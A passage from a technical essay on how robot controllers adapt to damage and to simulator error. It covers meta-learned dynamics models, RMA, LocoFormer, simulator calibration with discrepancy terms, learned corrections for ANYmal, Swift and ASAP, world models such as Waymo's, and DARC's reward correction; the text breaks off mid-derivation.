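A minute of failed gaits is too long for many tasks. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that adapts in under a second. A neural network with weights $\theta$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a planner uses these predictions, rather than stored behaviours, to compare many short sequences of actions. The robot takes the first action of a good sequence, then plans again.

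Before each plan, the program adjusts the network to fit the last $M$ steps, typically 16 or 32 in the simulated tests:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log \hat p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m,a_m)$$

This moves the weights a small distance, set by $\alpha$, in the direction that makes the recent outcomes more probable. If a leg has just failed, its commands have had no effect in the recent steps, and the adjusted network predicts that they will continue to have none. After acting, the program returns to the original weights $\theta$ and repeats the adjustment with new data.

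One small adjustment usually improves a neural network very little. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore used *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, to train the starting weights so that one adjustment would help a lot. During training, the program adjusted the network on one stretch of data and scored the adjusted network on the steps that followed. In the simulated tests that required fast adaptation, making the same kind of adjustment to a conventionally trained network gave worse results than leaving that network alone.

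The simulated robots included a four-legged one with a crippled leg and a two-legged one with a disabled joint. Training disabled a random leg or joint in each run. The tests disabled one that had always worked in training, or caused a failure in the middle of a run. With the same small amount of data, the meta-learned models did better than the other methods in all these tests. But training had already included crippled legs, and only the particular leg was new.

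The team's test on real hardware is stronger evidence because nothing in the training data resembled the damage. They used no simulator and instead collected about half an hour of data on each of three surfaces (carpet, polystyrene foam and turf) while a small six-legged robot moved at random. Then they removed one of its legs. The meta-learned model kept the robot closer to its intended path than a fixed model or one updated conventionally, although it had performed about the same as the fixed model on the familiar surfaces.

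The missing leg made the robot drift off its path. Each side has one motor that drives all three of its legs, so the robot can counter the drift by changing the relative speed of the two motors. Different surfaces probably require similar corrections, which may be why training on carpet and turf prepared the model for a lost leg.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to work while an outside force pushed it. The model trained on the widest range of forces did best, and one trained with no outside force did worst. Three models trained on ranges in between did about equally well against a force that none of them had been trained on. These results suggest that the training data had to include some variation of the right kind, but not the exact force used in the test.

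### Inferring hidden conditions from recent movement

Planning with a learned model takes a lot of computation at every step. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a policy that takes the hidden conditions as an input, and a second network that estimates them.

In simulation, the first network receives 17 numbers that no sensor on the real robot measures directly, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each of the 12 motors. An encoder compresses them to eight numbers, $z_t$, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so $z_t$ keeps whatever helps the robot walk. The second network then learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last half-second of states and actions. It can do this because the hidden conditions affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. The training data comes from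 walks in which the policy uses the second network's own estimates, including the bad early ones, so the network also learns from the stumbles its errors cause.

On the real robot, the estimate changes ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, with all weights fixed. In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained by plain domain randomization and 76.2% for one that received the true conditions. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. It weighs about 12 kilograms and carried payloads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest in training.

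None of these tests included a broken part. Training varied motor strength only between 90% and 110% of normal, and the real-world trials covered payloads and terrain. Evidence that this mechanism also works for damage comes from later projects that added faults to the training.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to estimate each joint's range of motion and the payload. Estimation takes about 0.4 seconds after a change. In ten trials per condition on a real four-legged robot, they compared a policy that received these estimates with the same policy given a description of an intact robot.

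| Condition | With adaptation | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg's joints limited to 30% of their range | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| One leg's joints limited to 10% of their range | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Payload of 5 kg | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Adaptation helped, but with the leg almost locked, seven of ten trials still ended in a fall or a dangerously fast joint movement. In the trials that worked, the robot used the stiff leg as a crutch.

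Gravina and colleagues used a much heavier robot, at 68 kilograms, which can't avoid falling by taking quick, small steps as a light one can. In each training run, a random joint lost power at a random moment. The policy set the stepping rate as well as the joint positions, and inferred the fault from the last three sets of sensor readings. On flat ground, the real robot kept walking after a rear knee lost power. The team tested it on steps and slopes only in simulation, where knee failures were generally the hardest to handle.

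Turrisi and colleagues trained a specialist network for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and two failed hind legs. Another network identifies the fault from recent movement and switches to the matching specialist, but no specialist exists for other faults. In simulation, the specialists' advantage over a single general network grew with the severity of the fault.

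*FT-WBC* (2026), which studies damaged walking robots that also carry an arm, describes recent work on faulty joints as covering a growing range of "predefined fault settings". Engineers have widened the simulator family to include these faults, so a dead motor is one more parameter value, like the benchmark's broken joints. Li and colleagues and Gravina and colleagues also used software to impose the faults in their tests on real robots, so these faults were as clean as the simulated ones. Real wear also changes a joint's stiffness, play and vibration, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators typically don't capture these changes.

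### A controller trained on 100,000 bodies

Engineers can also vary the whole body instead of listing faults. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots differed in the arrangement of their joints, their masses, the strength of their control signals and their joint limits. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer one from how the body moves.

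Half a second of history is too short for that. LocoFormer uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can draw on a long record of past states. One configuration uses the last 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. The record is kept after a fall, and training maximizes the total reward over several attempts, so a policy can benefit from an early fall if it learns from it how to move on the next attempt.

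The published measurements come from simulation. Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on models of ten existing robots absent from the training set, with 1,000 environments for each. Scores measure progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received a description of the body but had a short memory scored 0.78. A recurrent network, an older design with memory, scored only 0.37 after the same training. LocoFormer's results are strong for unfamiliar robots, but none of the robots in this test had broken parts.

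The evidence on damage consists of demonstrations with real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first, then began to take large swings from the thigh. This change took seven or eight seconds according to the main text and "tens of seconds" according to a caption. A wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they were released. A four-legged robot also had to balance on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors. It fell at first and walked stably on its third attempt.

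Skild AI employs all three researchers. Its *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes the same demonstrations and adds that a robot with missing lower legs flipped over when run by a controller trained for a single robot. Neither account gives the number of attempts or a success rate, so the demonstrations show that such recoveries can happen but not how often. The Robot Report, a trade publication, repeats the claims about lost limbs and jammed wheels but attributes them to the company.

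Other projects train policies on many robot bodies but don't test them on hidden damage. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy that walks on two, three or four legs, but the policy needs a file describing the robot's body, which would be wrong after an accident. *OmniAct* (2026) extends the approach to a million simulated robot arms and tests the policy on unfamiliar arms, but not on broken ones.

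### Why these robots recovered

Most of these successes may have occurred because the damage resembled something in a widened range of training conditions, or because the robot could try actions safely and see the results quickly.

Li and colleagues and Gravina and colleagues trained on the type of fault they tested, which explains their results. Similarity between training and test conditions probably explains part of LocoFormer's success too. Liu and colleagues say that training included no three-legged robots, but it did include widely varying joint limits, and a locked knee is similar to a knee with almost no range of motion. A wheel that no longer responds is similar to one with very weak control signals, and the policy had already learned to walk on other bodies. The stilts and the cut legs were less similar to the training set because they changed the legs' proportions beyond its range.

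Cully and colleagues' robot depended much more on safe trials, because its simulation did not include damage. A bad gait wasted a few seconds, and the robot could tolerate eight of them. The legged robots in the other projects and OpenAI's robot hand also got new measurements many times a second.

These explanations are hard to separate because LocoFormer's robots had varied training, quick feedback and the chance to try again after a fall. An experiment could separate them by giving the same damaged robot to policies trained on narrow and wide families, then repeating the comparison without allowing another attempt after a fall.

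### Losing a control surface in flight

An aircraft with a jammed rudder doesn't have time for a series of failed trials. If the jam makes it roll at 30 degrees per second, it will be upside down after six seconds. The six-legged robot took about a minute to find a new gait. An estimate that takes 0.4 seconds, as on Li and colleagues' robot, would be ready after the aircraft had rolled 12 degrees. If the designers also left jammed surfaces out of the model, both explanations suggest that the aircraft would be lost.

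*An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes an aircraft controller that recovered from a stuck rudder. The aircraft has more control surfaces than it needs. A learned model predicts the acceleration that each combination of surface positions will produce, and an allocator uses the model to choose the positions. In the failure scenario, the rudder sticks at a fixed angle after 1.5 seconds, a change that the model doesn't include. When the difference between the predicted and measured accelerations grows past a threshold, the controller starts updating the model's parameters. After a short disturbance, the aircraft follows its commands again, with the other surfaces moving more to compensate.

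The controller didn't need separate trials, because its ordinary commands already showed that the model was wrong. The fault was also easy to represent, because a stuck rudder stops responding to commands and adds a constant push to one side. Changing a few numbers in the model can account for both effects. The same model might not be able to describe damage that bent a wing and made the airflow unsteady, whatever numbers it used.

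Adaptation also can't supply force that the aircraft no longer has. Suppose the stuck rudder turns the nose with 4 units of force, and the remaining surfaces can produce at most 6 in the opposite direction. They can hold the aircraft straight, with 2 units left for gusts. If the rudder sticks where it produces 7 units, they can't, however accurate the updated model is.

Much of the research on damaged aircraft deals with milder faults. *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) reports stable simulated flight after a partial loss of control effectiveness, which is like the case of the cart whose steering has weakened but still turns it the right way.

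Real flights show that how much propeller damage a drone can tolerate can depend largely on its controller, even without learning. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) reports tests of small drones with one damaged propeller at a time. With one flight program, a pilot could no longer hover at 30% damage because the drone kept flying away. With another, the drones made 120 hovering flights at damage levels from zero to 55%. The paper attributes the greater tolerance mainly to the controller.

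## Correcting a simulator with real measurements

Engineers can measure the real system and use the measurements to improve the simulator before a policy trains in it. They usually start by calibrating the simulator's parameters. If the simulator's structure is wrong, the fitted values are only a compromise, and more data make them look more certain without correcting the structure.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

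Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show this with an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The simulator assumes that $y=\beta x$, where the parameter $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some of the effort to friction, and the losses grow with the effort:

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

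The true efficiency is the slope of this curve at zero effort, 0.65. At an effort of 4, a machine without losses would do 2.6 units of work, but this one does 2.17. The line stays straight for every value of $\beta$, so it cannot match the whole curve.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the estimates of $\beta$ that ordinary regression produces from noisy measurements. The number after each ± is one standard deviation.

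| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 11 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the true value lies 3 standard deviations above the estimate. With 91 measurements, it lies more than 6 above, because the extra data shrink the stated uncertainty without reducing the error.

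The bottom row gives the *best-fitting wrong parameter*, the value that the estimate approaches as the data grow without limit:

$$\theta^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\theta}\int\big(\zeta(x)-\eta(x,\theta)\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's output and $p(x)$ describes how often the engineer measures at each $x$. Because $p(x)$ is in the formula, the answer depends on where the measurements are taken. The machine has one true efficiency, but measurements at low effort give 0.605 and measurements at high effort give 0.529. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* calls the values that a calibration method estimates "target parameter values", to distinguish them from the values that an engineer may hope to learn.

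For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the best-fitting slope of 0.565 predicts the machine's work better on average than the true slope of 0.65 would. Outside that range, the fitted slope can be far off. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work, but the fitted line predicts 11.3.

In a second example from O'Hagan, an object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator uses an exponential cooling law, which is slightly wrong. Calibrated on 91 measurements from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. Calibrating on measurements up to time 4 gives a much better peak, 11.9 at time 2.5, but an initial heating rate of 12.8 when the true rate is 10. The regression distorts this physical quantity to compensate for the wrong cooling law.

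### The best-fitting simulator and the best policy

Suppose a policy chooses how much effort to put into the simple machine, up to a maximum of 40. Each unit of work earns 1 and each unit of effort costs 0.3. On the real machine, profit peaks at 1.34 with an effort of about 9.4. In the simulator, every unit of effort yields 0.565 units of work, however hard the machine is already running, so the trained policy always chooses 40, which loses 3.33 on the real machine.

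A simulator with $\beta=0.29$ fits the measurements far worse but produces a better policy. In this simulator, effort never yields a net gain, so the trained policy leaves the machine off and loses nothing. No value of $\beta$ leads to an effort of 9.4, because a straight line is always highest at one of the two extremes of effort.

Two papers by the same group treat this problem in general, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, and an extended version, *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2026). Engineers usually build simulators to predict accurately, while the policy has to earn a high return, and the two goals can conflict. The research literature calls this *objective mismatch*. A policy that is optimal in the simulator is also optimal in reality if

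$$\arg\max_a Q^*_\theta(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest real return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is its simulated counterpart. The simulator may get the returns themselves badly wrong as long as it puts the same action first. A van's simulator that allows 8 minutes for an 11-minute bridge still picks the bridge over a 16-minute tunnel. Ordinary calibration pays no attention to which errors change the best action. Anand and colleagues add that good data coverage doesn't remove the mismatch, and that it matters most in random environments where the reward has jumps or represents money.

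Their remedy is to tune the simulator by how well its policies perform in the real world:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi J_\theta(\pi)$$

An inner loop trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ in the simulator. An outer loop runs the policy in the real world and estimates how a small change to the policy's weights would affect the real return. Correcting the simulator also requires an estimate of how a small change to its parameters $\theta$ would alter the trained weights. Retraining for every possible change would take far too long, so Anand and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of the simulated return is zero at the end of training. They work out how the weights must move to keep it at zero when $\theta$ changes, then multiply the two effects to get the direction in which to adjust the simulator. They also prove that both loops can run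 at once, provided the policy changes faster than the simulator.

Often many settings of $\theta$ lead to equally good policies, so the method can pick the one that predicts best. It can also adjust the simulated reward, which would fix the machine example. With $\beta=0.565$ and an added artificial penalty of $0.014x^2$, the best simulated effort is about 9.5, which is almost exactly right, although the formula for the work is as wrong as before.

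A simulator tuned this way suits the task it was tuned on, but it can give the wrong answer when the task changes. If the price of effort fell to 0.2, the best real effort would rise to about 16, but the adjusted simulator would choose about 13. The outer loop also needs many real runs by policies that aren't good yet. The condition for optimality assumes that the simulator and reality have the same states, so the method can't add a state that the simulator lacks, such as a blocked bridge. So far the evidence is a proof of concept on simple examples, with a second simulation standing in for the real world.

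### Adding a discrepancy term

Statisticians have a more direct answer, which is to admit that the simulator is wrong and model the error as well. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed to describe each measurement $z_i$ as the simulator's output at the best parameter setting, plus a discrepancy, plus noise:

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

The discrepancy $\delta$ is an unknown function of $x$. Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled it with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the six-legged robot used to predict the speed of untried gaits. Without data, this model predicts a discrepancy of zero. They then estimated $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

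For the simple machine, this corrects predictions within the range of the data. With measurements at efforts up to 4, the prediction for an effort of 1.5 is right and improves as measurements accumulate. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much less certain, which reduces its overconfidence, but O'Hagan reports that it still misses the true value.

It misses because the data can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 explains this, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.18. The same is true at every other effort, so for any efficiency $\beta$, some discrepancy $\delta$ matches reality perfectly. Even unlimited measurements would reveal only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* points out that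 the mathematics is the same for *calibration*, which strictly means looking for a true physical value, and *tuning*, which only means looking for a value that makes the output fit.

Finding the true efficiency requires outside knowledge about the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. An engineer who understands friction knows that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows from there. O'Hagan expresses this by requiring that the discrepancy and its slope be zero at $x=0$, and that the discrepancy be decreasing at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy.

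Prediction outside the data is harder still. More measurements between 0 and 4 don't improve the prediction at 6, and further out the Gaussian process returns to zero, leaving only the straight line. This matters even to an engineer who only wants a good policy and doesn't care about the true $\beta$. At an effort of 4, another unit still yields about 0.45 units of work for a penalty of 0.3, so training pushes the policy beyond the measured range, towards the part of the simulator where nobody has corrected the error.

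### The same idea in robot learning

Roboticists use a version of the same equation for dynamics:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+g(s_t,a_t)$$

The *learned correction* $g$ is a regression model that estimates the discrepancy between the simulator and the real robot. To fit it, engineers record the real robot's states and actions. For each recorded step, they set the simulator to the recorded state, apply the recorded action, and subtract the simulated next state from the real one. They then train $g$ to predict these differences. They train the policy, or continue training it, in the corrected simulator, and run it on the robot without $g$, which is needed only to correct the simulator.

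A correction can supply a functional form that nobody knew how to write down. For example, if a cart's simulator has the wrong drag formula, the correction would grow with speed in whatever way fits the measurements. Engineers can also attach the correction at different points, and they chose a different one for each of three well-known robots.

### Learning how a motor responds

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) corrected only the part of the simulator they trusted least, the model of the joint actuators. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, has 12 joints. Rigid-body physics describes its legs well, but each joint contains a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software. An earlier hand-written model of this type of actuator needed nearly a hundred parameters.

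The team replaced the simulator's actuator model with a small neural network that predicts the torque a joint will produce. They collected data by having the robot move its feet up and down in waves of 5 to 10 centimetres, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while people pushed it. Recording all 12 joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. The wide range of frequencies was necessary because networks trained on a narrower range made the simulated joints oscillate unnaturally.

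Some of the quantities that determine the torque, such as the motor's own speed, are not measured. The network therefore receives each joint's current velocity and position error, along with their values from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history lets it estimate the unmeasured quantities well enough to predict the torque. On held-out data its average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an idealized motor that carries out every command instantly.

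Policies trained with the idealized motor, or with a hand-written model that the team tuned for more than a week, fell at the first step on the real robot. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without failing while taking random commands from a joystick. Another policy trained with the network ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record. The team also randomized the masses and dimensions of the simulated body, so the network wasn't the only thing that helped the policies transfer, but the policies that fell were trained with the same randomization.

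### Fifty seconds of flight

Swift, a racing drone, needed even less data. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues started with a detailed simulator that included the battery's falling voltage. They trained a first policy in it, then used that policy to fly the drone around the real track for three runs totaling about 50 seconds, while an external camera system recorded the drone's true position.

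The researchers used these flights to fit two corrections to the simulator. The first adds a missing acceleration to the simulated dynamics by averaging the errors from the five recorded moments, out of 800 to 1,000, that are most similar to the current one. The second, a Gaussian process, imitates the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts when fast flight blurs the camera image. Training repeatedly draws new patterns of drift from this process, so the policy learns to cope with a range of plausible errors. The policy then trained for another 20 million simulated steps, a fifth of the original number.

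Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four of the other ten by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift's method with others in simulation. When they made the aerodynamics or the position estimates realistic, a policy trained with domain randomization didn't complete a single lap, and neither did two other methods. Swift's method completed the track every time. The team acknowledges that the comparison favours Swift, because the other methods had no real data. With the same model of position errors, the other methods did better but still didn't finish reliably.

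All the data came from the track where Swift would race. The human pilots also had a week to practice there, so this wasn't unfair, but the result concerns a fixed course and an intact drone. Human pilots can carry on after a crash if the drone still flies, which Swift was not trained to do.

### Correcting the action

A humanoid robot is harder to correct, because it has more joints and falls over more easily. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, worked with the Unitree G1, which has 23 controllable joints, and taught it athletic movements copied from videos of people. They corrected the command that goes into the simulator and left its output alone:

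$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, $\Delta$ learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one does. Reinforcement learning trains $\Delta$ by rewarding it when the simulated robot ends up where the real one did and penalising large changes to the commands. The policy then trains in the altered simulator.

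The team compared the action correction with calibration and with a correction to the next state, using a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. They replayed recorded commands for one second and measured how far the robot's body parts ended up from their recorded positions. The average error was 81 millimetres without correction, 78 after calibration, 68 with the next-state correction and 38 with the action correction. The action correction had no advantage over a quarter of a second, so it helped by keeping small errors from accumulating.

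Training with the next-state correction made policies worse. On the hardest movements, these policies succeeded in only two thirds of cases, while policies trained without any correction always succeeded. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, probably because a next-state correction can put the robot in any state, including physically impossible ones, whereas the simulator still applies its own physics to a corrected action. However, an action correction can reproduce only effects that some command could cause. The van's only commands are "bridge" and "tunnel", and replacing one with the other can't make a crossing last an hour.

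On the real robot, correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, and two robots broke during the recording. The team therefore settled for 100 recordings and corrected only four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage the simulator represented poorly. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that wasn't in the recordings. The tests on the real robot compared the method only with an uncorrected policy.

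### Where corrections fail

A correction is reliable only near the data it was fitted to. When the trained ANYmal policies ran on the real robot, they moved the joints differently from the foot-waving used to collect the data, and the network's torque error rose by 31%, from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres. That was still far below the idealized motor model's error of 5.74. Further from the data, the correction depends on the type of model. A Gaussian process's correction fades to zero, leaving the simulator uncorrected. Swift's method still averages the five nearest samples, however distant they are, and a neural network may output almost any value.

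Engineers can repeat the cycle by recording the new policy and refitting the correction. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a second round changed almost nothing, which suggests that the first correction covered the states that the improved policy reached. A policy whose behaviour changed more would need more rounds.

A correction can also fail because its data lack a variable. If nobody records the charge of the cart's battery, a correction given only the speed and the command will learn an average torque, which is wrong on most hills. If it is also given the cart's response over the past second, it can distinguish a strong motor from a weak one. ANYmal's network works this way. But recent history helps only if the hidden factor has already affected it. If the van's earlier trips give no warning of a blockage, a correction fitted to its records predicts the average of 11.98 minutes every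 day, a crossing time that never occurs.

Finally, a correction describes the system as it was during the recording. Later changes matter less when the policy's feedback can absorb them. Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working for more than three months, during which the robot gained about 2 kilograms in some configurations and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Feedback cannot absorb a bridge closure in the same way when a policy has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Last month's measurements may correct the simulator's usual crossing time to the second, but a policy trained in it will still send the van onto the bridge on the morning it closes. New measurements from the deployed van could update the correction, but only after the van has met the closure.

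### Inferring the hidden cause from its effect

In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) criticize learned corrections for relying on history. A walking robot without cameras gets no warning before its foot strikes a raised block, so the same sensor readings and command can lead to quite different next states. A model that predicts from history averages over these states.

Their alternative relies on the policy training inside a simulator, where the block's position is known. The simulator first computes a step. A neural network then compresses the states before and after the step into a short list of numbers that represents the hidden cause of what happened, such as an early contact. A second network converts these numbers from their simulated form to their real form, and a third uses them to predict the state the real robot would have reached. The simulator continues from that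 state.

Nobody can make a real robot stumble the same way as a simulated one, so the translator has to learn from separate collections of simulated and real examples rather than matched pairs. It must produce numbers that another network can't distinguish from real ones, and translating those numbers back has to return the originals. Researchers developed this technique to turn one style of picture into another.

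In tests with two versions of a simulator, one standing in for reality, the method helped most on tasks where hidden events had the largest effect. For a four-legged robot carrying a loose 5-kilogram ball in a box, the method's squared prediction error was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a recurrent network that used history. For a robot arm under random pushes, the errors were 0.401 and 0.515, respectively. Errors still built up over long runs, partly because overwriting the robot's state leaves the physics engine's internal records out of date.

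On a real robot with a ball in a box, 20 minutes of recordings were enough to retrain the policy. The retrained policy's error in following turning commands was 0.18 radians per second, compared with 0.25 for the original policy and 0.33 for one retrained with domain randomization. The test on the real robot didn't include an ordinary learned correction, so the evidence that translation works better than correction comes only from simulation.

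Yao and colleagues say that translation can't recover a physical effect that is completely absent from the simulator. The simulated robot has to carry a ball of some kind before the method can learn how the real ball behaves. The method can therefore handle a hidden event that the simulator represents badly, but not one that the simulator lacks, like the crash on the bridge.

### Simulators learned from video

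Some newer simulators, called *world models*, have no hand-written equations to correct. They are neural networks that generate what the sensors would record next, given the recent past and the chosen action. They learn the dynamics from recordings, so nobody has to decide in advance which events can happen.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a world model that Waymo built for its driverless cars. Waymo started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce readings from the car's laser distance sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving commands, through the layout of roads, signals and other road users, or through a written description.

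The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road. Waymo's cars have encountered few or no such events in nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on its own recordings would be limited to what its cars had encountered. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company uses the generated worlds to train its driving technology on rare situations.

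Prompting a network to generate the simulation makes structural errors easier to address. Adding a closed road takes one sentence, whereas a conventional simulator would need new rules. The simulator family now consists of whatever the network can generate from the available prompts. This is much wider than a family defined by a list of parameters with fixed ranges, but also much harder to describe.

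An event still affects training only if somebody asks the network for it or the network produces it unprompted often enough. The network can recombine what its videos showed, but video records appearance better than forces. Footage of a flooded street shows the depth of the water and the floating furniture, but little about how much grip a tyre has left. Waymo notes that longer scenes also take more computing and are harder to keep stable, and it built a more efficient version of the model for them.

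A wide family also makes errors harder to notice. When a conventional simulator lacks a blocked state, the error is obvious because the road is never blocked. A world model produces a convincing blocked road even if the other drivers in it don't behave like real ones. If they always leave a gap for the robotaxi, the policy will learn to expect one.

Engineers can check the model on ordinary scenes by keeping some real drives out of the training data, starting the model from the first few seconds of each drive, giving it the car's actual commands, and comparing what it generates with what happened. One recording shows only one outcome, so a fair test has to compare how often each outcome occurs across many similar scenes. Waymo can also turn dashcam videos into simulations, which it considers the most realistic kind because they come from actual footage. But once the simulated car acts differently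 from the car in the video, the recording no longer shows what should follow. The same applies to the "what if" replays in which engineers test whether the car could have driven on instead of yielding.

If nobody has recorded an event, engineers have no real measurements to compare the simulation with. Waymo's announcement shows many generated scenes but no measurements of how faithfully they unfold. Engineers could still test parts of such an event, for instance by measuring braking distances in standing water on a test track and checking whether the generated car needs the same distance. How much accuracy they need depends on what the policy is meant to learn. A policy can learn to stop for a truck lying across the road from little more than a recognizable truck, but it needs accurate tire grip to learn how fast it can drive through floodwater.

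## Training on simulated and recorded real experience together

Engineers can apply a learned correction to the simulator before the policy trains in it, or they can leave the simulator unchanged and adjust how much the policy learns from each simulated step. A simulator lets the policy try any action in any state it reaches, though some outcomes will be wrong. Recorded real data contains the correct outcomes only for actions that were taken. Hybrid methods train one policy on both and use the real data to estimate which simulated steps are reliable.

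### A penalty for steps that look unreal

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called DARC. The policy practises only in the simulator, but DARC adds a correction to the reward for each simulated step:

$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

If a step is equally likely in the simulator and in reality, the correction is zero. If it has a 90% probability in the simulator and 9% in reality, the correction is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. A step that can't happen in reality gets an infinite penalty.

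The formula comes from describing good behaviour as a probability distribution over whole trips. In the ideal distribution, a trip $\tau$ is likely if the real dynamics can produce it and it earns a high reward:

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\; p_1(s_1)\prod_t P_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

A policy $\pi$ running in the simulator produces trips with probability

$$q(\tau)=p_1(s_1)\prod_t P_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

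DARC looks for the policy that brings $q$ closest to $p$. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log q(\tau)-\log p(\tau)$ over trips drawn from $q$. The starting-state terms cancel, and the products become sums:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \log P_{\text{sim}}-\log P_{\text{real}}+\log\pi-r_t\Big]+\text{constant}$$

To minimize this, the policy has to maximize the average of $r_t+\Delta r_t-\log\pi$. The first two terms are the corrected reward. The third rewards the policy for varying its choices, and many standard learning algorithms already include it.

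For any given state and action, the average correction is minus the KL divergence between the simulator's prediction and reality, so it is never positive. The policy therefore loses reward wherever the simulator is wrong, even if it is too pessimistic.

### Estimating the penalty with two classifiers

Engineers rarely know either probability in the formula. DARC estimates their ratio with two classifiers, networks that guess whether a step came from the simulator or the real world. One sees the state, the action and the next state. The other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

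$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}$$

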